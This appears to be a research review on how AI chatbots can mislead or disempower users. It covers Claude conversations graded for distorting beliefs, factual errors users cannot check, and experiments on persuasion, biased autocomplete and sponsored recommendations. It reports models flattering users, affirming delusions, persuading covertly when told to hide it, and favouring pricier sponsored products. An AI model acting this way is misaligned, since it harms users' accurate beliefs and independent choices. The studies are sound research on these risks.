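Sharma and colleagues looked for a narrower and more serious harm, disempowerment. They consider a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A transcript seldom shows a person's values, so the team mostly measured disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation would have one of these effects. If a chatbot confirms a user's delusion about a government plot, the conversation has severe potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality, whatever the user ends up believing.

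The sample was about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. A small model screened out those with little relevance, and Opus 4.5 graded the remaining 110,000 or so, from none to severe, on their potential to distort the user's perception of reality, value judgements or actions. The potential to distort perception of reality was severe in about 1 in 1,300 conversations in the full sample (0.076%). Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer, but each occurred in more than 1 in 10,000.

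The rates differed widely by subject. Moderate or severe cases occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in below 1% of those about software development. The AI usually distorted reality by agreeing emphatically with what the user already believed. It invented things outright much less often, so the study is not a count of factual errors, and its low rates do not contradict the high ones from WildChat.

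The team also counted actualised disempowerment, where the conversation contains signs that the distortion had taken place, such as a user saying they regretted sending a message the chatbot wrote. They found actualised distortion of beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (roughly 720 in the sample) and of actions in 0.018% (roughly 270), but none of value judgements. Most users who had adopted distorted beliefs continued to hold them, so a search for regret would have missed these users.

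### Ratings that rise with harm

Sharma and colleagues found above-average approval in rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of harm. Among actualised cases, approval was also above average where users had come to hold a false belief, but far below average where they had acted against their own values or taken on someone else's value judgement. The team's explanation is that regret is often the marker for these last two kinds, so the cases they could identify were those in which the user was already unhappy. The result for value judgements deserves little weight, because the team never found a clear example on which to test the classifier for that kind.

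A thumbs-down therefore seems to depend on whether the user recognises the harm, which undermines some common uses of ratings. Suppose a company's staff read only conversations that users rated badly. If 20% of ordinary rated conversations get a thumbs-down but only 10% of rated conversations with distorted advice do (both figures are invented), staff will be half as likely to see a rated conversation if it contains distorted advice. They would do better to read a random sample. Comparing two chatbot versions by approval rate is no more reliable, as OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update showed.

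Even trends in rated conversations are hard to interpret. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Claude may have changed, or its users may have become more willing to confide in it. Sharma and colleagues also suggest that as models make fewer basic mistakes, users may have fewer reasons to rate ordinary conversations, so troubling ones make up a larger share of those rated.

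The ratings do not show that flattery causes approval. Experiments on sycophantic advice can test that more directly. It is also uncertain whether training on human preferences would make the problem worse. Developers often use such preferences to build a preference model, which scores possible replies during training. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, generated 32 replies to each, and used a standard preference model to pick the best. Its picks were about as disempowering as the replies in general, even though users seemed to like disempowering replies.

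### Correcting for an imperfect classifier

A model's flags include false alarms and leave out cases it missed, so the share of conversations it flags can differ from the share that have the problem. Two numbers describe these errors. Sensitivity is the share of problem conversations that the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of sound conversations that it leaves alone. The derivation in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) adds up the correct flags and the false alarms:

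flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) credits to Rogan and Gladen's work of 1978:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For a rare harm, the answer depends heavily on the classifier's specificity. The table assumes a classifier that flags 1% of conversations and has 60% sensitivity.

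| Specificity | Estimated true rate | False alarms in every 1,000 flags |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.67% | 0 |
| 99.9% | 1.50% | about 100 |
| 99.5% | 0.84% | about 500 |
| 99% | 0% | 1,000 |

If specificity were half a percentage point lower, a harm estimated to affect 1 conversation in 120 might not exist. If it were lower still, the formula would give a negative rate, which *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) notes is meaningless. The developer would then know that at least one input is wrong or that chance has distorted the sample.

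To estimate sensitivity and specificity, a developer needs a calibration set, a group of conversations whose true status people have established by other means. The set has to be large because, even in 1,000 sound conversations, a classifier with 99.5% specificity should raise about five false alarms and one with 99% about ten, and chance could easily hide that difference. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) reports that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to barely more than 100%. A developer who reuses an old calibration set for a new chatbot has to assume that the classifier's error rates are the same for the new chatbot as for the old one. That assumption probably fails if the new chatbot's mistakes are more plausible.

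Neither large study provides what the formula needs. In Sharma and colleagues' study, one person graded 50 conversations on seven scales. Opus 4.5 gave the same grade 74% of the time and came within one grade 96% of the time. This agreement reasonably supports the broad patterns. But a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,300 would be enough to produce every severe flag for reality distortion, and a test on 50 conversations is too small to rule out a rate that low. The initial screening probably reduces false alarms, because two models must both flag a harmless conversation before it counts, but the team did not measure this effect. Screening can also miss harmful conversations. In a separate test, the screening model discarded about 12% of the conversations that the full classifier would have graded moderate or severe. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

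The correction also shows why the WildChat re-run is harder to interpret than the original labels. With a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, it lowers a flagged rate of 41.7% only slightly, to about 40%, but it lowers a flagged rate of 10% to zero. The older models almost certainly failed often, but it is much less clear how often the newer ones did.

### Beyond the reach of any reader

Calibration does not help detect an error that the people or models setting the standard share. Suppose medical guidance changed last year, and the chatbot and its judge were both trained on the earlier version. The judge will approve the outdated advice, and a second model trained on similar text may well agree. Human reviewers can check the current guidance, but Potts and Sudhof found that reviewing one conversation thoroughly could require extensive research and was often feasible only with AI help.

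Some effects are spread over many conversations. Sharma and colleagues describe users with health anxiety who repeatedly asked for reassurance, sometimes over more than 80 exchanges. If such a user opened a new chat for every question, someone reading each chat separately would see a sensible answer every time. The same problem arises across users. A chatbot might recommend one brand of pushchair to most of the parents who ask, with a fair reason each time. A company that compared thousands of these answers could detect the preference, but not how many parents it had swayed.

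A closer reading also cannot recover what happened after the chat. Someone who follows bad financial advice, loses his savings and tells only his wife may leave the same transcript as someone who reads the advice and ignores it.

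## Factual errors that users cannot check

For most questions about health, law, money or the news, users get no equivalent of the error message that reveals a mistake in code. A programmer who asks a chatbot for a short script usually learns within a minute whether it runs. If the script calls a function that does not exist, the program stops with an error message, which she pastes into the chat to ask for a fix. The mistake does her little harm, and the log now contains a correction that the chatbot's developer can learn from.

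### Goods that the buyer cannot judge

Economists sort goods by when buyers can judge their quality. Buyers can inspect search goods, such as clothes, before they pay, but they can judge experience goods, such as wine, only by using them (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, *The Economics of Credence Goods*). Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality is hard or expensive to judge even after use. Repairs and medical treatment are the usual examples.

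With a credence good, customers can learn little about the quality of the service from the result. As *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* points out, new brake shoes work just as well if there was nothing wrong with the old ones, and a tooth that was in perfect condition at the last check-up can still start to hurt.

The same answer can be a credence good for one person, such as the man with the statin, but not for another, such as a pharmacist. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Doctors' families may differ from other patients in other ways, but the gap is what one would expect if sellers oversell to customers who cannot check. Code can also be a credence good. If a script runs but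 leaves the last row out of a total, a user who does not add up the column by hand will miss the error.

Users often discover a legal error too late to do anything about it. Suppose a worker asks how long he has to challenge his dismissal, and the chatbot says six months when the law allows three. If he files in the fifth month, the tribunal rejects his claim, and he learns that the answer was wrong. But if the chatbot wrongly tells him that he has no case, he doesn't file a claim and so never learns of the error.

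Errors in financial advice can be hard to detect because market changes also affect the outcome. Suppose a woman asks whether to pay off her mortgage early or pay more into her pension, and the reply omits that her employer would match her pension contributions. Thirty years later she has less money than she could have had, but she cannot tell how much of the shortfall came from the advice and how much from changes in interest rates, house prices and stock markets. If property did well, she may even think the advice was good.

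A false answer about the news may have no consequences for the reader. Someone who gets the wrong result of a foreign election from a chatbot will probably keep believing it until they happen to hear otherwise, and by then they may have forgotten where they got it.

### How often news answers are wrong

The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on one of the largest tests of AI answers about the news, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In the study, 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries put news questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. According to ASIS International, professional journalists scored more than 3,000 answers on criteria that included accuracy, sourcing, separation of opinion from fact, and whether the answer gave enough context.

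The study found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers, but this is not the share of answers that were false. The most common significant issue was sourcing, which affected 31% of answers, for example when an assistant attributed an incorrect claim to a broadcaster that had not made it. Major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information, affected 20% of answers, and this figure is more relevant to a reader who simply believes the assistant. The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds* reports that 81% of answers had some problem when minor ones are included.

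Gemini did much worse than the other three assistants. *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* says 76% of its answers had a significant issue. The full report by the EBU and BBC attributes this mostly to sourcing. Gemini had significant sourcing issues in 72% of its answers, while every other assistant had them in fewer than 25%. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three had significant issues of any kind in about 35% of their answers on average.

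Many of the errors would be hard for an ordinary reader to notice. Reporter.gr's *Διεθνής μελέτη αποκαλύπτει σοβαρά λάθη και παραπληροφόρηση από βοηθούς Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης*, a Greek news report on the study, describes Copilot giving the wrong results for Portugal's parliamentary elections because it left out the May 2025 vote. A Canadian reader might not notice this mistake, though a Portuguese voter probably would.

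These percentages are shares of answers to the study's own questions, which may be harder or easier than the questions people usually ask. The journalists who scored the answers know the news well, so they are good judges of accuracy. But they work for organisations with a stake in how assistants use and credit their reporting, which may have made the journalists stricter about sourcing.

The figures are also getting old. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that it was still citing the October 2025 results at a UN event in July 2026. The nearest thing to a repeat is a Polish replication from January 2026. Writing for the research organisation that ran the replication, Markowska (2026) reports similar results in *Jak sztuczna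 inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*.

### Health answers and what they leave out

More recent figures for health come from *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), whose updated version includes tests from May and June 2026. The study uses 100 cases built from real written requests in which a doctor asked a specialist for advice about a patient. A panel of 29 physicians rated 4,249 actions a doctor might take in those cases, with three physicians rating each. A model makes an error of commission if it recommends an action the panel considered inappropriate, and an error of omission if it leaves out one the panel considered necessary. An error counts as severe only if all three raters considered it severe.

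The main analysis covered 20 recent general-purpose models and four medical tools that search reference sources before answering. Depending on the system, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained a potentially severe error. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

Omissions are especially hard for a user to catch, because there is no false sentence to look up. If the man with the statin had asked only how to take his new antibiotic, and the chatbot had given correct advice about doses and meals without mentioning the statin, he could have checked every sentence and found it true.

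The rates describe what might happen if a doctor treated the model's reply as complete specialist advice, not the share of patients harmed. They may not apply to the short, informal questions that laypeople ask. The study's automated grader also often counted advice as missing when the reply implied it without stating it, and many of the omissions concerned counselling or follow-up.

The grading may have been lenient in another respect. It covers only actions on the panel's list, so it could miss a harmful suggestion that nobody anticipated and make errors of commission look rarer than they are. Other medical tests that use checklists have this weakness. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's o3 to answer questions from three medical benchmarks, had another model plant a single error in each answer, and scored both versions against the benchmark's checklist.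 The score often stayed the same. In one example, the planted error changed a dose a hundredfold. Two clinicians reviewed each of 117 altered answers, and in 80% of these reviews the clinician judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. The checklists caught errors best when they named the specific fact to check, which requires somebody to predict the error first.

Omissions also vary between questions in ways users could hardly predict. *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of clinical omissions, grades replies from 0 to 4 for the harm their omissions could do. On one question about harm reduction, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 averaged 3.2 over five attempts, while Gemini averaged 0.2 and Anthropic's Opus 0. But GPT-5.2 scored 0 on five of the ten questions in the "Golden Hour" group. A user who had found it thorough on those five would have had no warning of its omissions on the harm-reduction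 question.

### Whether readers can tell

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, tested whether readers who cannot verify an answer can still sense that something is wrong with it. They took 150 medical questions from a telemedicine site where doctors reply to the public and had GPT-3, an early language model, answer them. Four physicians rated the answers, and the team classed 56% as high accuracy and 44% as low accuracy.

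In the main experiment, 96 online participants each read ten questions, each with one answer, without knowing the source of the answers. The answers came from a set of 30 by doctors, 30 high-accuracy ones by GPT-3 and 30 low-accuracy ones by GPT-3. Every row of the table except the first shows average ratings from 1 to 5.

| Participants' judgement | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI answers | Low-accuracy AI answers |
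|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Understood the answer | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |
| Answer is trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Answer is complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would look for more information | 3.94 | 3.65 | 3.88 |

Participants noticed only a small difference in quality between the low-accuracy and high-accuracy AI answers. They rejected 13% of the low-accuracy answers as invalid, compared with 5% of the high-accuracy ones. The gap in trust between the two was 0.2 points, about a fifth of a standard deviation. Low-accuracy AI answers also scored slightly higher than doctors' answers on validity, trust, completeness and willingness to follow the advice, but none of these differences was statistically significant. In a separate experiment, 98 people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written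 each answer. They were right about half the time, and were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

An answer could be labelled "low accuracy" even if three of the four physicians marked it "maybe" accurate and the fourth marked it accurate. These physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers, which seems to have affected their judgement. When six other physicians rated AI and doctors' answers without knowing the source, their accuracy ratings did not differ significantly between the two. The study therefore suggests that laypeople can barely tell stronger medical answers from weaker ones, but it is weaker evidence that they would accept dangerous advice. The participants also only imagined being the patient, and a real patient might read the answers more carefully, or might be too worried to.

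### Clear prose and unopened links

Readers can judge whether an answer is clear much more easily than whether it is correct. In Shekar and colleagues' experiment, low-accuracy AI answers had their largest advantage over doctors' answers in how well participants felt they understood them, and that difference was statistically significant. Some of the doctors' replies were hurried and garbled. Readers can often reasonably take a person's muddled explanation as a sign of muddled thinking, but language models write fluently whether or not their facts are right. However, the experiment did not isolate the effect of style, and the three groups of answers did not differ significantly in length or on a standard readability score.

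A confident tone removes another cue that an answer needs checking. A friend who says "I think it's three months, but look it up" warns you while answering. A toolkit that accompanies the EBU and BBC's study lists an over-confident tone as a failure, along with invented sources and links, and sources that readers cannot easily check.

A citation could let readers check a chatbot's answer, but only if they open the link and compare the page with the claim. Dulleck and Kerschbamer's article on mechanics opens with similar advice, which is to ask for the replaced part of your car so that you can see that the mechanic really replaced it and perhaps whether it was faulty. Readers who don't check the source may still find the answer more convincing because it cites one. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands they cite* (Reeves, 2026) describes a survey suggesting that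 trust in an AI answer depends heavily on the news brands it cites. If the cited outlet never made the claim, readers may believe the error because they trust the outlet.

Surveys suggest that most people do not open the links in chatbot answers. In *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, Reeves (2026) reports that one in four ChatGPT users say they click through. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* gives a much lower figure from the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026*, which covers 27 markets: 4% say they always or often click from chatbots to the original sources, compared with 19% for search engines. The Decoder's summary describes the 4% as a share of chatbot users, but its main text describes it as a share of all respondents. If the main text is right, as many as 40% of people who use chatbots for news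 might click often, because only about 10% of people use them for news in a given week. Both surveys rely on what people say they do, and people who open a page may not check the chatbot's claim against it.

Some people ask the AI system to do the checking. ECO's *Só 8% das pessoas usam IA para notícias* (2026) reports that, in the nine-country survey for the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), 28% of those who use AI for news use it to evaluate a source. In the same survey, 72% of this group said they trust the answers they get.

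### Fewer errors, less checking

The number of errors that users end up believing depends on how often the system is wrong and how often they catch it:

uncaught errors per answer = error rate × (1 − share of errors that users catch)

Suppose 10% of answers are wrong and users catch half of the errors, so 5% of answers leave the user with a false belief. Now suppose a better model is wrong in 2% of answers, but users trust it more and so catch only one error in ten. Then 1.8% of answers contain an uncaught error. Errors have fallen by 80%, but uncaught errors have fallen by only 64%. If the better model were wrong in 6% of answers and users still caught one error in ten, uncaught errors would rise from 5% to 5.4%. This effect has a limit, because once users catch no errors, any further fall in the error rate reduces uncaught errors by the same proportion.

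Checking less can be sensible when answers become more accurate. Suppose looking up an answer takes £1 worth of a user's time and always exposes an error, while believing a wrong answer costs her £20 on average. Checking is worthwhile as long as more than 5% of answers are wrong. If the error rate falls from 6% to 4%, she should stop. Her uncaught errors then rise from none to 4% of answers, but she is better off because she loses an average of 80p per answer instead of spending £1.

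A user deciding whether to check a chatbot's answer needs to know how often it is wrong. She cannot learn this from experience when the answers are credence goods, whose quality she cannot judge even after using them. She knows how the chatbot did on recipes, emails and code, where she could judge the results. If she assumes that it is just as reliable on drug interactions, she may stop checking where checking matters most. In a survey cited in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), 63% of Americans considered AI-generated health information at least somewhat reliable.

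Wu and colleagues argue that accurate systems make doctors more prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without scrutiny, and so make the remaining errors more likely to reach patients. Their study did not measure whether doctors check less as models improve, and surveys of trust do not show this either. The Decoder reports that 44% of chatbot users trust AI-generated news, compared with 17% of non-users, but people who already trusted AI may have been more willing to use chatbots. A direct test would randomly assign people to systems with different error rates and record how often they looked something up to check an answer.

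### Compared with whom

A defender of chatbots can object that error rates mean little without a comparison. People who don't ask a chatbot may use a search engine, ask a friend or do nothing, and any of these can also turn out badly. Professional advice can be biased, since a mechanic or surgeon may profit from selling more work than the customer needs.

Some evidence supports the objection. Wu and colleagues scored a hypothetical response that recommended nothing, and it had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any model they tested. In their randomised study, 101 US physicians each wrote treatment plans for six cases, some with conventional resources only and some with access to AI. The plans scored higher when the physicians had access to GPT-5.4, but the gain was modest and physicians left out many of its good suggestions. When Shekar and colleagues' raters did not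 know who had written the answers, they rated even GPT-3's about as highly as those of the doctors on the telemedicine site.

Most of this evidence concerns what doctors do with AI, or how good an answer looks to a doctor. The results may not carry over to laypeople. In an Oxford trial, members of the public who used a chatbot to assess medical scenarios did no better than those who used their usual methods. Even if a chatbot is better than no help, someone who would otherwise have phoned a pharmacist could be worse off using it. For news, the EBU and BBC scored only the four assistants, so we cannot tell from their figures whether a reader would have learned more from a search. The comparison matters because, in the Reuters Institute's survey, the share of generative AI users who said they now use search engines less was 13 percentage points higher than the share who said they use them more.

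An average benefit can also hide harm to one group. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a chatbot warns of a dangerous drug interaction 90% of the time. Of every 100 people who ask it, 60 would otherwise have asked a pharmacist, who gives the warning 99% of the time, and 40 would have asked nobody. Without the chatbot, about 41 of the 100 would miss the warning, and with it ten would. But among the 60 who would have asked a pharmacist, the number who miss it rises from fewer than one to six. A trial that reported only the overall result would not reveal this. To detect it, researchers could ask participants beforehand whom they would normally consult, and report the results for each group separately.

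## Steering of opinions and decisions

A chatbot can change what people think without telling them anything false. For example, it might answer a thousand questions about rent control accurately, but give one side the stronger arguments in 700 answers and the other side in 300. An economist could defend any single answer. The bias appears only across the whole set, so users who each see one answer can't notice it.

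A user whose opinion changes after talking to a chatbot has little reason to suspect that it steered her. She remembers the arguments and finds them convincing, so the new opinion feels like her own. Often nothing has gone wrong, since people should change their minds when they hear good arguments. But an equally accurate answer that she never saw might have persuaded her of the opposite view by selecting different arguments.

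Three claims about steering are easily confused, and the evidence for them differs in strength. Experiments strongly support the claim that models can persuade people when told to. The evidence that models flatter users without being told to is good, while the evidence that they lean politically unprompted is patchier. There is very little evidence on whether people who use real products have changed their views or choices as a result.

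### Models told to persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether conversations with language models changed the views of 76,977 UK adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 models, and rated it again. The researchers told each model which position to argue for. Averaged across versions of the test, agreement moved 9.4 points further towards that position than in a control group that had no persuasive conversation. This figure is the shift on the agreement scale, not the percentage of people who changed sides.

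Models were most persuasive when the researchers told them to supply facts and evidence. This moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than half a point on average. But the instruction to use facts made the most persuasive models less accurate. For a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate with that instruction, compared with 78% with other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and prompt, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The errors seem to be a by-product, because telling one model to use made-up information did not make it more persuasive. A company that trained a chatbot to be convincing might therefore make it less truthful without meaning to.

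In a later series of experiments, participants discussed UK policies by text with either a person or an AI, without being told which (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). The AI moved opinions 8.2 points more than ordinary members of the public did, 5.9 more than professional canvassers, and 4.6 more than elite debaters, who had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. After the debaters had practised against the AI and studied what it would have written in their place, the AI still moved opinions 4.1 points more than they did.

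The lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person. This cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to about 12, which suggests that the volume of information matters a great deal. Participants' sense that a partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. A company therefore could not rely on complaints to learn that a persuasive chatbot was getting more of its facts wrong.

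Most of the change in opinion fades. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 participants from the 2026 experiments, typically ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. In a separate test, the AI had persuaded people to give about 15p more of a £1 bonus to charity than canvassers had, but four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. Many people talk to chatbots every week, but these experiments were not designed to test whether repeated conversations sustain or increase the effect.

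Views of well-known politicians may be harder to change than views on policy. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment with over 2,000 participants in which a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her in about six minutes.

### Writing with a biased assistant

A writing assistant that suggests the next few words can influence people's opinions less conspicuously than a chatbot that debates a policy with them. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. Their posts leaned towards the assistant's position, according to 500 independent judges, and so did their answers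 in a later survey of their own attitudes.

Most participants did not notice that the assistant was biased, according to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023). Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said that writing with the assistant doesn't feel like being persuaded: "I'm expressing my own thoughts with some aid."

*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports the same effect in two further experiments with 2,582 participants in total. Participants again moved towards the AI's position, and most were again unaware of the bias. A short news summary from Particle.news, *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, puts the shift at roughly half a point on a scale from 1 to 5. That would be about 12 points on a 100-point scale, similar to the immediate effect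 of an AI that argues openly. The figure needs some caution because it comes from a news summary.

According to the same summary, attitudes shifted even among people who did not accept the suggested text. If so, the usual records would understate the influence. A company can count accepted suggestions, but its logs don't distinguish a writer who rejects a suggestion and keeps thinking about it from one who was not influenced.

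*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, 2026) offers an explanation of how this happens, based on interviews with 19 writers and an analysis of 1,291 writing sessions. Reading and evaluating the AI's suggestions became a central part of the work and replaced some of the writers' own thinking about what to say. The writers felt in full control because they could edit every sentence, but the suggestions strongly influenced which ideas they considered.

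In all the experiments that measured users' attitudes, researchers deliberately biased the assistant. These experiments show that a biased assistant can shift its users' views, but not that the assistants in ordinary email programs are biased.

### Advice that takes the user's side

A chatbot can also affect what people do about problems in their own lives. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 800 people to recall a real conflict with someone they knew and discuss it with an AI. They randomly assigned half the participants to a model that endorsed their actions and half to one that did not.

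After eight exchanges, people who had talked to the flattering model were more convinced that they had been in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by about half a point. The effects were larger in two further experiments, in which a total of 1,605 participants each read one reply about an imagined conflict. In letters that participants wrote to the other person, 50% apologised or admitted fault after flattering advice, compared with 75% after critical advice.

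Participants nevertheless preferred the flattering model. In the live conversations, they rated its replies 9% higher for quality, trusted it more, and were 13% more willing to return to it. Participants were randomly assigned to a model, so these results are better evidence that agreement itself wins approval than the ratings of ordinary Claude conversations are. A developer that chose between the two models by thumbs-up ratings and return visits would probably release the flattering one, even though it made users less willing to apologise.

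Many participants also called the flattering model "objective", "fair" or "honest". In one of the experiments with imagined conflicts, the researchers told some participants that the advice came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Participants trusted the source less when told it was an AI, but the advice affected them just as much.

The experiments compared endorsement only with disapproval and had no neutral model, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval. We therefore can't tell from the results how much of the gap comes from flattery making people more self-righteous and how much from criticism making them less so. Feeling in the right is also not always bad, since some participants in the live conversations may have treated the other person well and had nothing to apologise for. The live experiment also recorded only what people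 said they would do, not whether they later made up with anyone.

### Recommendations with a sponsor

Shopping offers a clearer test, because researchers can see which product a person picks. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 frequent readers of e-books choose a book to keep from a real catalogue. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored and promoted them in different ways to different groups. Afterwards they asked participants whether anything had seemed promoted and, if so, which books. Each participant's score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they had noticed no promotion. The last column of the table gives the average score.

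| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that listed them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

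Putting sponsored books first made little difference compared with random choice, which would have led 20% of people to one. Telling the chatbot to promote them had a large effect. About 73% of people chose an unsponsored book when the chatbot described all books neutrally, but about 39% did when it promoted the sponsored ones. On balance, persuasion redirected nearly half of the people who would otherwise have chosen an unsponsored book. Five different models had similar effects.

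Hiding the promotion made it less effective, but it still influenced many more people than a good position in the list did. Only 15% of participants in the hidden-promotion group reported any bias, so a shop that used this method would probably receive very few complaints about it.

The experiment shows more clearly that participants lost independent choice than that they lost value. The researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so those books were on average no worse than the rest. When participants could swap their book for a dollar, the share who kept it did not differ significantly between the groups. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, that share fell by about five percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion, so most people who had kept their book still chose to keep it.

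Real sponsors have no reason to pick products at random, and the sponsored product may be the more expensive one. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier test in which most of 23 leading models, when mildly encouraged by the company running the service, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. In the paper's own tests on twelve models, a short prompt asking for a table worked as a defence. Anyone can type that prompt, but a traveller who doesn't suspect a problem has no particular reason to.

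AI companies already have a commercial motive to steer users. According to the same paper, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026, and Google extended advertising to its AI search summaries in 2025. None of these experiments tested whether any company goes further and tells its model to favour advertisers in its answers.

### Whether warnings help

General warnings did little in most of these experiments. Labels and an advance warning reduced the share of people who chose a sponsored book by less than six percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. Naaman told Scientific American that his team had warned participants about the biased writing assistant before and after they used it, and that their attitudes still shifted.

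A more pointed warning had a larger effect. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.1 tried to talk 2,144 Americans out of an economic belief that most academic economists reject, for instance about the benefits of rent control. Some participants first read that ChatGPT was biased against their own political party, alongside a photograph of OpenAI's head with a politician from the opposing party.

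On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points without a warning and by 0.86 points with the strongest warning, a 28% smaller drop. Among people who had held the belief strongly, 34% reversed their view without a warning and 22% with the strongest one. In the transcripts, warned participants wrote more and argued back more. A vaguer message, which mentioned bias but not its direction, had less effect than either of the partisan warnings. People may find it easier to resist persuasion when they know which view it favors.

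The warning may have reduced the model's persuasive effect by more than 28%. Everyone in the experiment talked to the model, so we don't know how answers would have changed without a conversation. The researchers had selected people who expressed a particular belief, and some of them would probably have expressed it less strongly when asked again anyway. If that explains part of the fall, the model persuaded people less than it seems, and the warning removed a larger share of that persuasion.

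This kind of warning is still a poor safeguard. The model's arguments supported the position most economists hold, so people who resisted them mostly kept a mistaken belief. A warning that makes users distrust everything a chatbot tells them about politics may protect them from slanted answers, but it will also keep good answers from correcting their mistakes.

### Models that lean without instructions

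In the experiments on sponsored books and political persuasion, the model had instructions about what to promote. A user of an ordinary chatbot might reasonably ask whether it favors certain products or views even without such instructions.

AI models fairly clearly flatter users. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models over 11,000 requests for advice and descriptions of doubtful behaviour, without asking them to flatter anyone. The models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than people did. They also sided with the writer in 51% of posts from an internet forum whose members had judged that writer to be in the wrong. This comparison exaggerates the gap between models and people, because the researchers chose only posts with that verdict. Their selection set the human approval rate at zero, although a single human adviser would surely have sided with some of the writers. The overall pattern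 held when the team compared the models with paid crowdworkers instead. The models included GPT-4o and others of its generation, so current rates may differ.

The flattering model in the live experiment endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models did, so the experiment resembles ordinary use more closely than one that instructs a model to argue for a policy. The Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues flagged are further evidence that models sometimes affirm real users' distorted beliefs.

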